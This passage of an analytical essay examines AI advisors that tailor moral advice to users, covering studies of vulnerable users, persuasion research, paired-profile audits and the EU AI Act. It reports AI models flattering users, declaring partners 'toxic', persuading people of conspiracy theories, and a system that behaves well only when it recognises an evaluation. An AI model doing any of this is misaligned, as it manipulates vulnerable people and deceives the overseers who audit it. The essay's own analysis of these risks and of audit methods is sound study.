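Experiments assign people to an advisor, but in real life people choose when to consult one, and some do so when they are in trouble. *Who's in Charge?* uses AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 showed severe "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that the user systematically handed moral judgement over to the AI. At the paper's illustrative volume of 100 million conversations a day, that would be between 10,000 and 100,000 such conversations daily.

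The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 moderate and severe cases. Users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong". They asked most often about other people in their lives, and next most often about their own conduct. The AI called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", declared actions right or wrong and told people to end relationships, and users seldom pushed back.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Among moderate and severe cases, social troubles such as isolation, relationship crises and conflict were the most common, followed by mental health problems such as depression, anxiety and trauma. Problems with money, housing and physical health came next. Some of the most severely affected users were bereaved or overburdened by caring for someone, so a person in the daughter's position could easily be among them.

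The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. This is a correlation for all three kinds of risk combined, not for moral judgement alone. People in trouble have more reason to ask for help, and the same AI model rated both vulnerability and risk from the same transcript, so signs of distress may have influenced both ratings. The study also doesn't show that Claude exploited anyone's weakness or tailored its arguments.

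The researchers also detected no conversation in which a user's values had actually been distorted. But their method could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so it would miss people whose values had shifted without their noticing. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Training a model on such ratings could therefore encourage it to give vulnerable people the verdicts they ask for.

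### The missing experiment

Like the live-chat experiments, these studies didn't compare two advisors that defend the same moral verdict when only one of them knows the user. They also didn't test an advisor that knew of a user's lasting weakness and used it. The headset study came closest to that, but it used a momentary physical state and involved no moral decision. The sycophancy experiments changed the verdict as well as the way the AI argued for it.

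This is partly because a realistic trial would be unethical. Researchers would have to find people who were grieving, lonely or prone to guilt, hide what the advisor knew about them, and push them towards a decision that mattered. If the method worked, somebody might move a parent into a care home, or refuse to, because of an experiment. Wei and colleagues avoided personalised health, financial and safety decisions for similar reasons. Lawmakers who ban the exploitation of vulnerability therefore have to act without a direct measurement of its effect on moral decisions.

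Researchers could fill part of the gap safely. They could measure how prone volunteers are to guilt, ask them to advise an invented family, and compare how a generic argument and one that appeals to guilt affect their advice, explaining the purpose afterwards. This would show whether guilt-prone people are more easily persuaded by appeals to guilt, though probably not how strongly the same appeal works on someone worrying about her own father. A second kind of trial could study real decisions, with users' consent, by withholding information that an assistant would otherwise use. Researchers could hide stored signs of distress from the assistant for a random half of its users and ask everyone some months later whether they stood by their decisions.

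## What a ban would cost

Lawmakers who act without that evidence may also ban something useful, and how useful depends on the kind of tailoring. If tailoring only makes sound advice more persuasive, users lose at most that added persuasion, which is little or nothing for most profiles. But some tailoring makes advice correct or easier to understand, and persuasion figures don't measure either benefit.

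### Facts that change the answer

Suppose the daughter asks the advisor a second question. Her brother wants to borrow £2,000, and she wants to know whether she has to lend it. An advisor that knows nothing about them could reply that adults don't owe each other loans, and that she should help only if she can afford to lose the money. That is sensible advice for many families, but any one of these facts would make it wrong:

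- He once paid her rent for three months, and she promised to do the same for him if he ever needed it. The advice now tells her she is free to break her word.
- He gambles, and wants the money to win back what he has lost. She may be able to afford the loan, but it would harm him.
- She has promised the same £2,000 to her father for a night carer. She could bear to lose it, but he couldn't.

If the advisor only listed the exceptions, the user would have trouble finding the one that applies to her. Five relevant yes-or-no facts make 32 combinations, and part of her question is which facts matter.

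Hardly anyone in this debate wants to forbid advisors from using facts about a user's situation, but a carelessly drafted rule could do so. A ban on adapting advice to personal data would cover a promise the user made as well as her feelings of guilt. A ban on using stored data would do less harm, because the advisor could still ask her questions and would miss mainly what she didn't think to mention.

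### Explanations people can follow

Health researchers have tailored leaflets and messages by computer since the 1990s, so they have the longest record of what tailoring achieves. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), a meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues, combined 57 studies of printed material with 58,454 participants and found an average correlation of 0.074 between tailoring and a change in health behaviour. A correlation that size would arise if 54% of people given tailored material changed their behaviour and 46% of the others did.

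Later reviews found effects of about the same size. A 2010 review by Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi covered 88 studies with 106,243 participants. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* reports that 56% of people who received tailored messages kept up regular mammograms, compared with 50% of those who didn't. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (Hao, Goetze and colleagues, 2023) found that, among people with or at risk of long-term conditions, tailored messages increased exercise by 0.29 standard deviations compared with no messages, but by only 0.16 compared with general health information. An effect of 0.16 means that the average person in the tailored group exercised more than about 56% of those who got general information.

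How much tailoring appears to help depends on what it is compared with, as it does in advertising. In *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, tailored messages beat no message in all six studies that compared them, but clearly beat a generic exercise message in only one of six.

These programmes also mix several kinds of tailoring. The messages that Hao and colleagues reviewed could draw on people's names, their obstacles to exercise or how much they had done so far. Advising a woman with bad knees to swim instead of run uses a fact about her to choose the advice itself, so we can't tell from the 0.16 how much a clearer explanation adds by itself. The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues is a closer test because it tailored only the explanation. The personal analogies made the answers easier to read but no more persuasive, which isn't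 a failure, because the purpose of an honest explanation is to help people understand.

None of these figures measures understanding, and the evidence is thinnest for the people who would probably lose most from a ban. *A Scoping Review of Tailored Self-management Interventions among Adults* covers people whose neurological or musculoskeletal conditions limit their movement. It found some evidence that tailored programmes helped, but little that explained why. The samples had limited cultural diversity, and few studies reported participants' income, race or ethnicity. Noar and colleagues had suggested that health literacy might affect how much tailoring helps. This is plausible, since people who already understand the standard leaflet have less to gain from a simpler one.

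An advisor could avoid part of this problem by writing plainly for everyone. "He knows he might fall, and he still says no" is clearer than "he has made an informed refusal", whatever the reader's education. But some users' needs conflict. Someone with memory problems may need one short step at a time, while another user needs every consideration at once to compare them. A blind user may want the options read out in sequence, though a sighted one would find a table quicker. Any single format would exclude somebody, and a ban would have almost no benefit, because fitting the explanation to the user adds so little persuasion.

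### Arguments from values the user holds

Moral reframing is the best-studied form of arguing from an audience's values. Experiments published in 2015 made it well known. American liberals and conservatives read short articles defending positions their side usually opposes. Some articles appealed to values typical of the position's supporters, and others to values typical of the reader's side. The researchers then measured readers' support for the position on a five-point scale.

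Conservatives supported same-sex marriage 0.58 points more after reading that same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans than after reading that all citizens deserve equal treatment. Liberals supported military spending 0.52 points more when the article described the armed forces as a way out of poverty than when it appealed to national strength and unity. These estimates are for people clearly to the right or left of the average participant. The marriage experiment also had a group that read about the history of skiing. The patriotic article raised conservatives' support by 0.52 points compared with that group, while the equality article made no detectable difference, so the gap between the two articles wasn't just the result of the equality article irritating conservatives.

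People seldom appeal to their opponents' values unprompted. When the researchers asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to values that conservatives stress more than liberals do, and 34% wrote something that contradicted those values. An AI advisor that appealed to users' own values might help them understand positions they usually hear defended only in terms of their opponents' values.

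Tailoring can also produce arguments that an honest advisor shouldn't use, however well they fit the user. One example is the article that best persuaded conservatives to support the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. It warned that uninsured people mean more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. The article appealed to purity, which conservatives tend to value more than liberals do, but it probably worked through disgust at the sick. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, 73% of 249 American liberals chose a reframed message when they had to persuade conservatives about the environment, and those who objected mainly cited integrity.

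Later work suggests that matching is often unnecessary. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 375 Americans for their views on nine moral issues, such as suicide and hate speech, and asked again about a week later. Before answering the second time, some people read arguments from loyalty, authority or purity, some read arguments from care or fairness, and some read nothing. This is the average change towards the position defended, on a scale from −100 to 100:

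| Readers | No argument | Loyalty, authority or purity | Care or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both groups, and conservatives responded no better to arguments about the values that supposedly set them apart. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the comparison among conservatives is about 7 points, so either kind of argument could still have a modest advantage.

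Party is also a poor guide to what a person values. In three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues found that most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. Matching the message to each person's top value helped only modestly. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, appeals to care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported refugees, but had no effect on what they did for refugees. In conversations with AI, as described earlier, models told to appeal to moral values were less persuasive than models given a basic instruction.

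An advisor that argued from care and fairness with everyone would therefore be only slightly less persuasive. But a better reason to argue from the user's values is that some questions can't be answered without them. If the daughter asks what her church would have her do about her father, an advisor banned from reasoning from her faith couldn't answer her, and that loss would be the same whatever the size of the reframing effect.

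### Answering what someone actually believes

The most impressive results for tailored argument come from conversations about conspiracy theories. In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, people described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and an AI model then argued against that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell substantially and was still lower two months later, but the experiments didn't include an untailored conversation, so the role of tailoring was unclear from them.

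*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed other ingredients one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The table shows some of the results, with belief measured from 0 to 100. The experiments used different models, so only figures from the same experiment are comparable.

| Version | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Full conversation | 10.9 |
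| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Full conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. A single message kept an estimated 79% of it (interval 58% to 101%). The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the other ingredients may still have made smaller contributions.

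All of these versions kept the tailoring, and even the single message addressed the participant's own theory and evidence. People who changed their minds mostly credited facts and arguments that addressed their claims, but they hadn't seen a general rebuttal, so they couldn't compare the two.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) compared AI conversation with a text that was the same for everyone. They ran one experiment days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and another after the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, a political activist. The AI conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with a fact sheet. The fact sheet itself therefore lowered belief by only about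 one point. But it just listed what was known, while the AI argued and answered objections. A fairer test would give people a rebuttal that the AI had written for another believer in the same theory.

If the whole difference came from tailoring, a ban that forced AI systems to give everybody the same text would reduce the effect by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, far more than the other studies suggest. A ban on psychological targeting would not reduce it at all, because the AI was answering the reasons people gave for their beliefs, as a good debater would, and needed no information about their personalities.

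For moral advice, these results matter mainly where a decision depends on facts. Moral or political judgements made up about 6% of the AI's claims in the first *Just the Facts* experiment and 2% in the second. If the daughter believes that every care home neglects its residents, an advisor can ask why and answer with inspection reports. It has no similar record to show her how much her father's independence is worth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that the method can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. In that research, people named a theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. So the ability to answer someone's own reasons is worth protecting only in an advisor that is careful about the truth.

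### Gentleness and motivational interviewing

The honest benefits of targeting a user's psychology are harder to find. Matching messages to personality has helped sell a weekend in Rome, but no experiment has yet shown that it helps people make better moral decisions. Emotional appeals in general also did badly against conspiracy theories. When the AI argued without facts, it used stories and feelings, and 91% of its first messages asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Belief fell by about a third as much as in the full conversation, which included facts. The AI didn't match these appeals to anyone's personality, so matched appeals might do better, but an advisor that gave them up could still use facts, its most effective method.

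If tailoring has only a small effect, the arguments for and against a ban are both weaker. Playing on the daughter's guilt would barely make her more likely to accept good advice, so little would be lost by forbidding it, but it would also barely make her more likely to accept bad advice. Supporters of a ban would then have to argue that covert pressure wrongs her even when it fails. Opponents would need to show that tailoring has a benefit other than persuasion, and the best candidates for such a benefit come from counselling.

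Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are unsure about changing, such as heavy drinkers who half want to stop. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what the client has said and draws out the client's own reasons for change. When the client resists, the counsellor stops pushing. The method depends on close attention to the client's state of mind, so a strict ban on adapting to the user's psychology might rule it out.

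Most of motivational interviewing would survive a ban on profiles, because the counsellor starts the same way with everyone and the client supplies the reasons. Related methods also work without a profile. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments in which canvassers lastingly reduced prejudice by exchanging stories with people without judging them. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4's motivational interviews about politics did no better than a generic message. Those participants weren't trying to change a habit, so the result is weak evidence about the method's value in treatment.

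The method also assumes that somebody has chosen a goal. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to stay neutral when it isn't their place to prefer an outcome, for example when a client is deciding whether to donate a kidney. The same usually applies when someone is deciding whether to overrule a parent. If the daughter has decided to apologise to her brother but keeps putting it off, an advisor can properly draw out her reasons for doing it. If she hasn't decided whether to overrule her father, an advisor using the same technique would steer her while seeming only to listen.

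Distress is a harder case. Suppose she writes late at night: "I shouted at Dad and now I can't stop crying. I think I have to put him in a home." A good friend would answer gently, tell her that one outburst doesn't make her a bad daughter, and suggest that she not decide tonight. An advisor that ignored her distress might reply with a list of considerations and a link to local care homes.

Experiments suggest that gentleness does little to make an AI more persuasive. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told their AI to inform people instead of persuading them, it made much less effort to build rapport, but belief fell just as far. Yazan and colleagues found that warmth didn't increase trust, perhaps because people already found the neutral assistant fairly warm, at 4.49 out of 7. But neither group studied people in distress, and friends are gentle for reasons other than winning arguments.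 Under a ban, an advisor could still use a considerate tone with everyone, which would preserve some of the benefit. But it couldn't respond to signs that a user was upset by suggesting that they wait until morning.

### Users who need more care

A user who reveals a vulnerability may need different advice because of it. Suppose a woman asks whether it would be wrong to break her marriage vows by leaving, and mentions that her husband reads her messages and has threatened her. Telling her to share her feelings with him, which might suit an ordinary unhappy marriage, could put her in danger. An advisor that wasn't allowed to act on her vulnerability would have to ignore the threats and the monitoring when it advised her.

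Such cases are a small share of conversations, but there are many of them. If one conversation in 300 shows signs of severe vulnerability, as in the study of Claude described earlier, a service's 100 million daily conversations would include more than 300,000 such cases.

Extra care also has drawbacks when the advisor has to guess who needs it. Suppose it recognises 90% of severely vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else (both figures are invented). Among 300,000 conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 severely vulnerable users and about 15,000 others. Only about one flagged user in 18 would be severely vulnerable, and the rest might be treated as if they were fragile. Much of the benefit of tailoring comes from acting on what people disclose, so a ban on guessing would lose less of that benefit than one that also made advisors ignore disclosures.

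### One outlook for everybody

Gârbacea worries that a uniform model imposes majority values, and the reframing experiments suggest which values these might be. If an advisor had to use the same arguments with everyone, its developers would have good reason to choose arguments based on care and fairness, which persuade both liberals and conservatives. Users would then hear less about loyalty, authority and the sacred, including the duty to honour one's parents.

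Public opinion may already be moving this way without AI. Jansson and Strimling cite research on 74 moral issues over 44 years, in which the balance of care and fairness arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast American opinion changed, while arguments from the other values explained little. An advisor that repeated the most widely accepted arguments to millions of people might speed up this change. Whether that would be a loss depends on which moral views are right, so a regulator shouldn't cause it by accident. A ban limited to psychological targeting wouldn't have this effect, because the advisor could still explain what loyalty or a religious duty requires.

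### Leaving for another advisor

Users who dislike a restricted advisor may switch to one that ignores the ban. Suppose targeting does one unit of harm to each user before the ban. Afterwards, it does none to those who stay and four units to each user who switches. The ban then increases total harm if more than a quarter of users switch. In general, if targeting does n times as much harm to each user who switches as it did before the ban, the ban increases total harm when more than 1/n of users switch.

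Nobody has measured that share for moral advice, but it probably depends on what a ban takes away. The daughter would notice if her advisor forgot her father's illness, refused to discuss her faith or answered her distress with a checklist. She would also notice if it stopped agreeing with her, and she might miss the agreement, since most people in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred sycophantic replies. She would be much less likely to notice if it stopped choosing images to suit her guilt, because she never knew it did.

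## Where a line could be drawn and how it could be checked

If users can't tell when an advisor is playing on their guilt, someone else has to check. A workable rule must therefore separate the tailoring people need from the tailoring they would object to, in a way an outsider can test. There are several compromises between banning all tailoring and allowing all of it.

### Six rules for one question

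Suppose the advisor knows about the daughter's promise, her faith, her job as a nurse and her tendency to feel guilty, and she asks again whether to overrule her father.

| Rule | What the advisor could still tell her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No tailoring at all | "Independence and safety both matter, and families differ." | It has to ignore her promise and his refusal |
| No use of traits or vulnerabilities | "He has said no, and you promised." | It may also have to ignore her exhaustion, which limits the care she can give |
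| The same reasons for everyone, with only the explanation varied | One argument, in a nurse's or a layman's version | A guilt-laden picture can pass as an "example" |
| Tailoring only on request | Whatever she has asked for | She may ask on a bad night, or ask for flattery |
| Disclosure of what it used | Anything, if it names the information behind it | Its account may be untrue |
| A vulnerability may be used to protect but not to persuade | "You're worn out. Leave this until the morning." | Protection can favour one option too |

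A total ban on tailoring fails because it makes some advice wrong. Taken literally, it would also forbid the advisor to respond to what the user has just written, so every user would get the same text.

A ban on using traits and vulnerabilities restricts which kinds of information the advisor can use, but what matters is how it uses them. A religious user's faith is part of her identity, so a ban with a broad list of traits would stop the advisor from telling her what her church teaches. Lawmakers could exempt anything she raises herself, but if she writes that she feels sick at the thought of breaking her word, the exemption would also cover her guilt.

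"The same reasons for everyone" makes sense if it means the same reasons for anyone in the same situation, since most people haven't promised their father anything. Another daughter with the same father and the same promise should then hear the same case, whatever her temperament. This rule would stop the advisor from leaving out a consideration because the user's profile suggests she would take it badly, and an examiner can check compliance by comparing the premises in two answers. To close the loophole about examples, the rule would have to let them vary with what the user finds familiar but not with what she finds painful.

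Tailoring on request respects a user's consent, provided the request is specific. If she says "be hard on me" because she keeps losing her nerve on Sunday nights, the advisor shouldn't still be hard on her next month when she asks about lending her brother money. She also can't consent for other people affected by her decision, a limit that hardly arises when someone is buying shoes. She can ask the advisor just to tell her that moving her father is right, but he is the one who would have to move, and he hasn't agreed to let the advisor flatter her about it.

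General notices seem to give people little protection, so a disclosure rule would have to require specific ones, such as "I mentioned your promise because you told me about it in June." An examiner could test such a statement by deleting the promise from the advisor's memory and asking the same question again. If the answer stays the same, but changes when the examiner deletes a note about the user's guilt, the disclosure was false.

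The rule about protection has a parallel in European law. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* does not count systems that detect a driver's fatigue and tell him to rest as exploiting a vulnerability. But a fatigue alarm works the same way wherever the driver is going, while an advisor may already favour one answer. Suppose the daughter writes at midnight that she is about to sign the care home's form, and the advisor suggests sleeping on it. It should suggest the same if she writes, just as tired, that she is about to resign from her job to look after him. If it urges delay only in the first case, it is using her tiredness to steer her. Even equal treatment isn't always neutral, because if the care home will give the place to someone else at nine, waiting until morning means losing it.

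### Inference without a profile

Rules about personal data depend on an inspector being able to find the data, but a model can respond to a trait that nobody has recorded. Eder and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's wording revealed their personality. Introverts, for instance, use fewer words about social life.

Suppose the daughter has put her father's name on a care home's waiting list without telling him, and now asks whether she should. Here are two ways of asking:

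- "My father is 84 and has fallen twice. I've put his name on a care home's waiting list without telling him. Should I tell him?"
- "Sorry, you must get this all the time. Dad's 84 and he's fallen twice, and I've put his name on a care home's waiting list without telling him, and I keep going over and over it. Should I tell him?"

She doesn't say in the second message that she is anxious, but most readers would guess it. A language model has learned from human writing how people reply to messages that sound like this. It may answer the second one differently without producing the word "anxious", and an inspector who searched its memory for a psychological profile would find none. Deleting stored profiles would not stop this kind of tailoring.

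Telling the model to ignore the user's state of mind might help, but nobody should assume it works. A second program could also rewrite each message as a plain statement of facts before it reaches the advisor. The two messages above would then become identical. But "I shouted at Dad and now I can't stop crying" would become "the user argued with her father", and the advisor would lose the sign that she needs gentleness and perhaps a night's sleep.

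Every reply from an AI advisor has some tone, but that does not make tailoring its moral advice unavoidable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it is pointless to wish "choice architecture" away, because every choice reaches people in some frame. Koralus answers that calling every frame architecture is as unhelpful as calling the layout of an old city that grew without a plan "urban planning". He adds that many different ways of framing a choice lead to roughly the same decisions on average. Likewise, a developer cannot remove every trace of the user from a reply, but can test whether anxious people get different moral advice and retrain the model if they do. This favours rules about the advice over rules about what information the advisor has about the user.

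### An audit with two profiles

An auditor can test what the advisor says by giving it the same dilemma many times and changing one thing about the user. Suppose the auditor writes two profiles of the daughter, identical except that one describes her as calm and the other as anxious. The auditor then asks 100 times under each profile whether she should tell her father about the waiting list, starting a new conversation each time. Repetition matters because chatbots vary their answers even when the question stays the same.

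Suppose the advisor answers "tell him" 80 times for the calm daughter and 55 times for the anxious one. The gap is 25 percentage points. Its margin of error comes from a standard formula, in which *p* is the share of "tell him" answers under each profile and *n* is the number of trials per profile:

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With 0.80, 0.55 and 100, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0016 + 0.0025), or about 12.5 points. The 95% interval for the 25-point difference therefore runs from about 12 to 38 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

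A hundred trials are enough to detect a gap this large, but not a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, the auditor would need about 1,100 trials per profile, which is still practical because the machine answers in seconds. A five-point fall matters at scale because one anxious user in 20 would get different advice.

Two more groups of trials would make the result easier to interpret. The first would give the advisor no profile. If it answers "tell him" 79 times in 100, the mention of anxiety has probably lowered the figure, whereas 56 would suggest that the mention of calmness has raised it. The second would use profiles that differ in something irrelevant, such as whether the daughter prefers tea or coffee. A gap between those profiles would show that almost any change of wording affects the advisor's answers, which is a separate fault.

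The interval covers only random variation in answers to this one question. An advisor might treat anxious people differently when the question is about care homes but not when it is about loans, so a serious audit would use dozens of dilemmas, each worded in several ways. It would also have to allow for the number of traits it tested. If an auditor tests 20 traits that make no difference and uses the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant.

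The same method works when the advisor has no profile. The auditor sends the calm and anxious versions of the message and counts the answers as before. Writing messages that differ only in tone is hard, because a phrase like "I can't cope" is also evidence about how much care she can give. Independent readers could list the facts in each version, and the auditor could discard any pair whose lists differ.

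### When a gap is a fault

Her father has a strong claim to know that he is on the waiting list, and her nervousness doesn't weaken that claim. So a 25-point gap looks like a fault. The advisor may be predicting that an anxious user wants to be told she can say nothing, and answering accordingly, which would be sycophancy.

However, the auditor should read the answers before deciding. Suppose they divide like this:

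| Advice | Calm profile | Anxious profile |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him | 80 | 55 |
| Tell him, but wait until your brother can be there | 12 | 33 |
| Don't tell him | 8 | 12 |

Most of the gap is now in advice about when and how she should tell him. An anxious person may explain herself better with her brother there, so her anxiety is a reasonable ground for that advice. The difference in "don't tell him" answers is only 4 points, with an interval from about −4 to 12, so it could be due to chance. If the last two rows for the anxious profile were swapped, giving 33 answers of "don't tell him", the advisor would be excusing anxious people from honesty.

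On other questions, the user's anxiety is relevant to the verdict itself. Suppose the daughter asks whether she should move in with her father and care for him alone at night. If she is so anxious that she would stop sleeping, that counts against the plan for both their sakes. An advisor that gave the calm and the anxious daughter the same answer 80 times out of 100 would pass a crude audit while giving one of them bad advice.

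A useful test is whether the advisor could state the trait openly as a reason and defend it. "You're very anxious, so nights alone with him could make you ill" is a reason the user can examine, but "You're very anxious, so he doesn't need to know" isn't much of a reason. Auditors should record which traits they consider relevant to each dilemma before they see any results. Otherwise a company can always think of an explanation afterwards for differences in how its advisor treats users. People will disagree about some cases, and an audit can't settle those disagreements because it can only show that the advisor treats two people differently.

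Counting verdicts also misses psychological targeting. The advisor might tell both daughters to be honest 80 times out of 100, but frighten only the anxious one into it. So the auditor needs a second count. People who don't know which profile produced an answer could mark whether it appeals to guilt, for example by describing the father finding the care home's letter by himself. If they find such appeals in 4 of the 100 calm answers and 31 of the 100 anxious ones, the gap is 27 points, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 37. That would be strong evidence of targeting even if the verdicts matched.

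Checking the protective rule requires a similar comparison, in which the same tired daughter leans towards the care home in one set of trials and against it in the other. Evaluators count how often the advisor suggests waiting in each set.

An audit that uses single questions can't show what happens over a month of conversations, though the auditor could have another AI model play the daughter for longer. A system might also behave well only during tests. The European Commission describes nearly this case, in which a system recognises an evaluation, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Auditors could make their tests harder to recognise by adapting real users' questions, with their permission. Differences in what the advisor says also don't measure how far anyone was persuaded, so the audit suits a rule about conduct better than one that requires proof of harm.

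### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act does require actual or likely harm. Article 5 contains two bans that might apply to a moral advisor. Point (a), as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead the person to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm" to her or to others.

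Point (b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

Neither ban depends on a commercial or political aim, so an advisor designed only to help isn't exempt. According to the European Commission, point (a) can apply even when no human intended manipulation, for instance because the system learned it from training data or from people's ratings. This avoids much of the puzzle about intention that Graff describes. But a provider that has taken proper precautions is safe if the manipulation is merely incidental. A company that had run paired-profile audits and corrected the gaps would have useful evidence of such precautions.

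The law also more or less supports the disputed view that awareness doesn't always protect people. The European Commission's Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends manipulation to techniques that people know about but are "not able to control or resist". An advisor that admitted choosing an image because of the daughter's guilt could therefore still count as manipulative.

The picture of the father at the window could count as a manipulative technique. One of the European Commission's examples of such a technique is "personalised manipulation", in which a system uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, or exploits an individual's vulnerabilities, until significant harm results. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the affected group would respond, but for closely tailored messages they may consider the particular person instead.

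The remaining conditions are harder to meet. The picture would have to impair her judgement substantially, and most experiments have found that personal information adds only a little persuasion. It would also have to make significant harm likely, and the main kinds of harm the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Her father's broken hip would count, since the harm can fall on another person. Being led to break a promise would not count unless it led to a listed harm. If the advice was sound and all went well, the advisor would not have broken any ban in Article 5, however it had persuaded her. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it considers lawful under Article 5 because significant harm is unlikely. Benn and Lazar could probably accept that result more easily than Jongepier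 and Wieland could.

Point (b) doesn't cover most of what critics of tailoring fear. Proneness to guilt isn't on its list. The Commission expressly excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, though exploiting loneliness could still fall under point (a). Debt or temporary unemployment can qualify as an economic situation, and a long-term anxiety disorder might qualify as a disability. So the daughter's protection under point (b) could depend on whether her anxiety amounts to a disability, which has little to do with how the advisor treated her.

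*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

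Lawmakers have since amended Article 5, but not on this subject. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, describes two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. They concern sexual or intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

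Other European laws have lower thresholds. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it covers commercial practices, so an advisor with nothing to sell would probably fall outside it. Data protection law applies whether or not anyone is selling. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that its fairness principle rules out using personal data in ways that are unexpected, misleading or unjustifiably detrimental to the person. If an advisor worked out from the daughter's calendar and emails that she was prone to guilt, then used that guilt to press her, she could reasonably argue that the use was unexpected. That may be a more promising basis for a complaint than Article 5, though she would first have to find out that the advisor had used her data this way.

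### Borrowing from the rules on political advertising

The EU restricts tailoring more directly in politics. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) covers techniques that use personal data, including inferred data, to address a political advertisement to particular people or keep it from others, "usually with tailored content". According to the European Commission, the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

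Osborne Clarke, a law firm, summarises the main conditions for targeting political advertising online. The data must come from the person concerned, who must have given explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. The profiling must not involve special categories of data, which in European law include health, religious belief and political opinions. Nobody may target people known to be at least a year below voting age.

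The regulation wouldn't apply to the care-home question, which is private. It concerns services normally paid for, and messages that come from political actors or are "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a law. Other moral questions can come closer to political advertising. If the country were holding a referendum on assisted dying and the daughter asked how to vote, an advisor that simply answered would probably not be advertising, but it probably would be if a campaign had paid the operator to favour one side.

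Lawmakers might be tempted to extend these conditions to moral advice. The table compares the likely result with Article 5 as it stands.

| Kind of tailoring | Article 5 of the AI Act | Political-advertising conditions, if extended |
|---|---|---|
| Using the user's facts | Allowed | Her promise allowed with consent; her father's falls barred |
| Fitting the explanation | Allowed | Her job allowed with consent |
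| Arguing from the user's values | Allowed | Her faith barred, even with consent |
| Targeting the user's psychology | Banned only if it distorts her decision and significant harm is likely | Her proneness to guilt allowed with consent, unless it counts as health data |
| Sycophancy | Banned only if it amounts to manipulation or deception and significant harm is likely | Restricted only where it relies on personal data |

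In the care-home case, the extended rule would bar most of what the advisor should use and allow what it shouldn't. The advisor couldn't consider the father's falls, both because they are health data and because his daughter, not he, disclosed them. It couldn't answer her question about her own church, but it could use her guilt once she had ticked a consent box. These conditions make more sense for political campaigns, because voters haven't asked a party to reason from their religion, while people who seek moral advice often want the advisor to do so.

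Separate consent is worth borrowing, though. Letting an advisor remember a promise is different from letting it use what it remembers to persuade, and a single switch labelled "memory" doesn't distinguish between them. Publicity is useful too. Political advertisements must carry a label, and sponsors who use targeting must also indicate which audience they targeted. The European Commission is building a public repository of online political advertisements and adopted detailed technical arrangements for it in April 2026. Nobody could publish people's private conversations about their parents in the same way, but a company could publish the dilemmas, profiles and results of its audits. Critics could then at least see how its advisor's advice varied, which would restore some of the public scrutiny that is lost when arguments are made in private.

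### Rules that developers write for themselves

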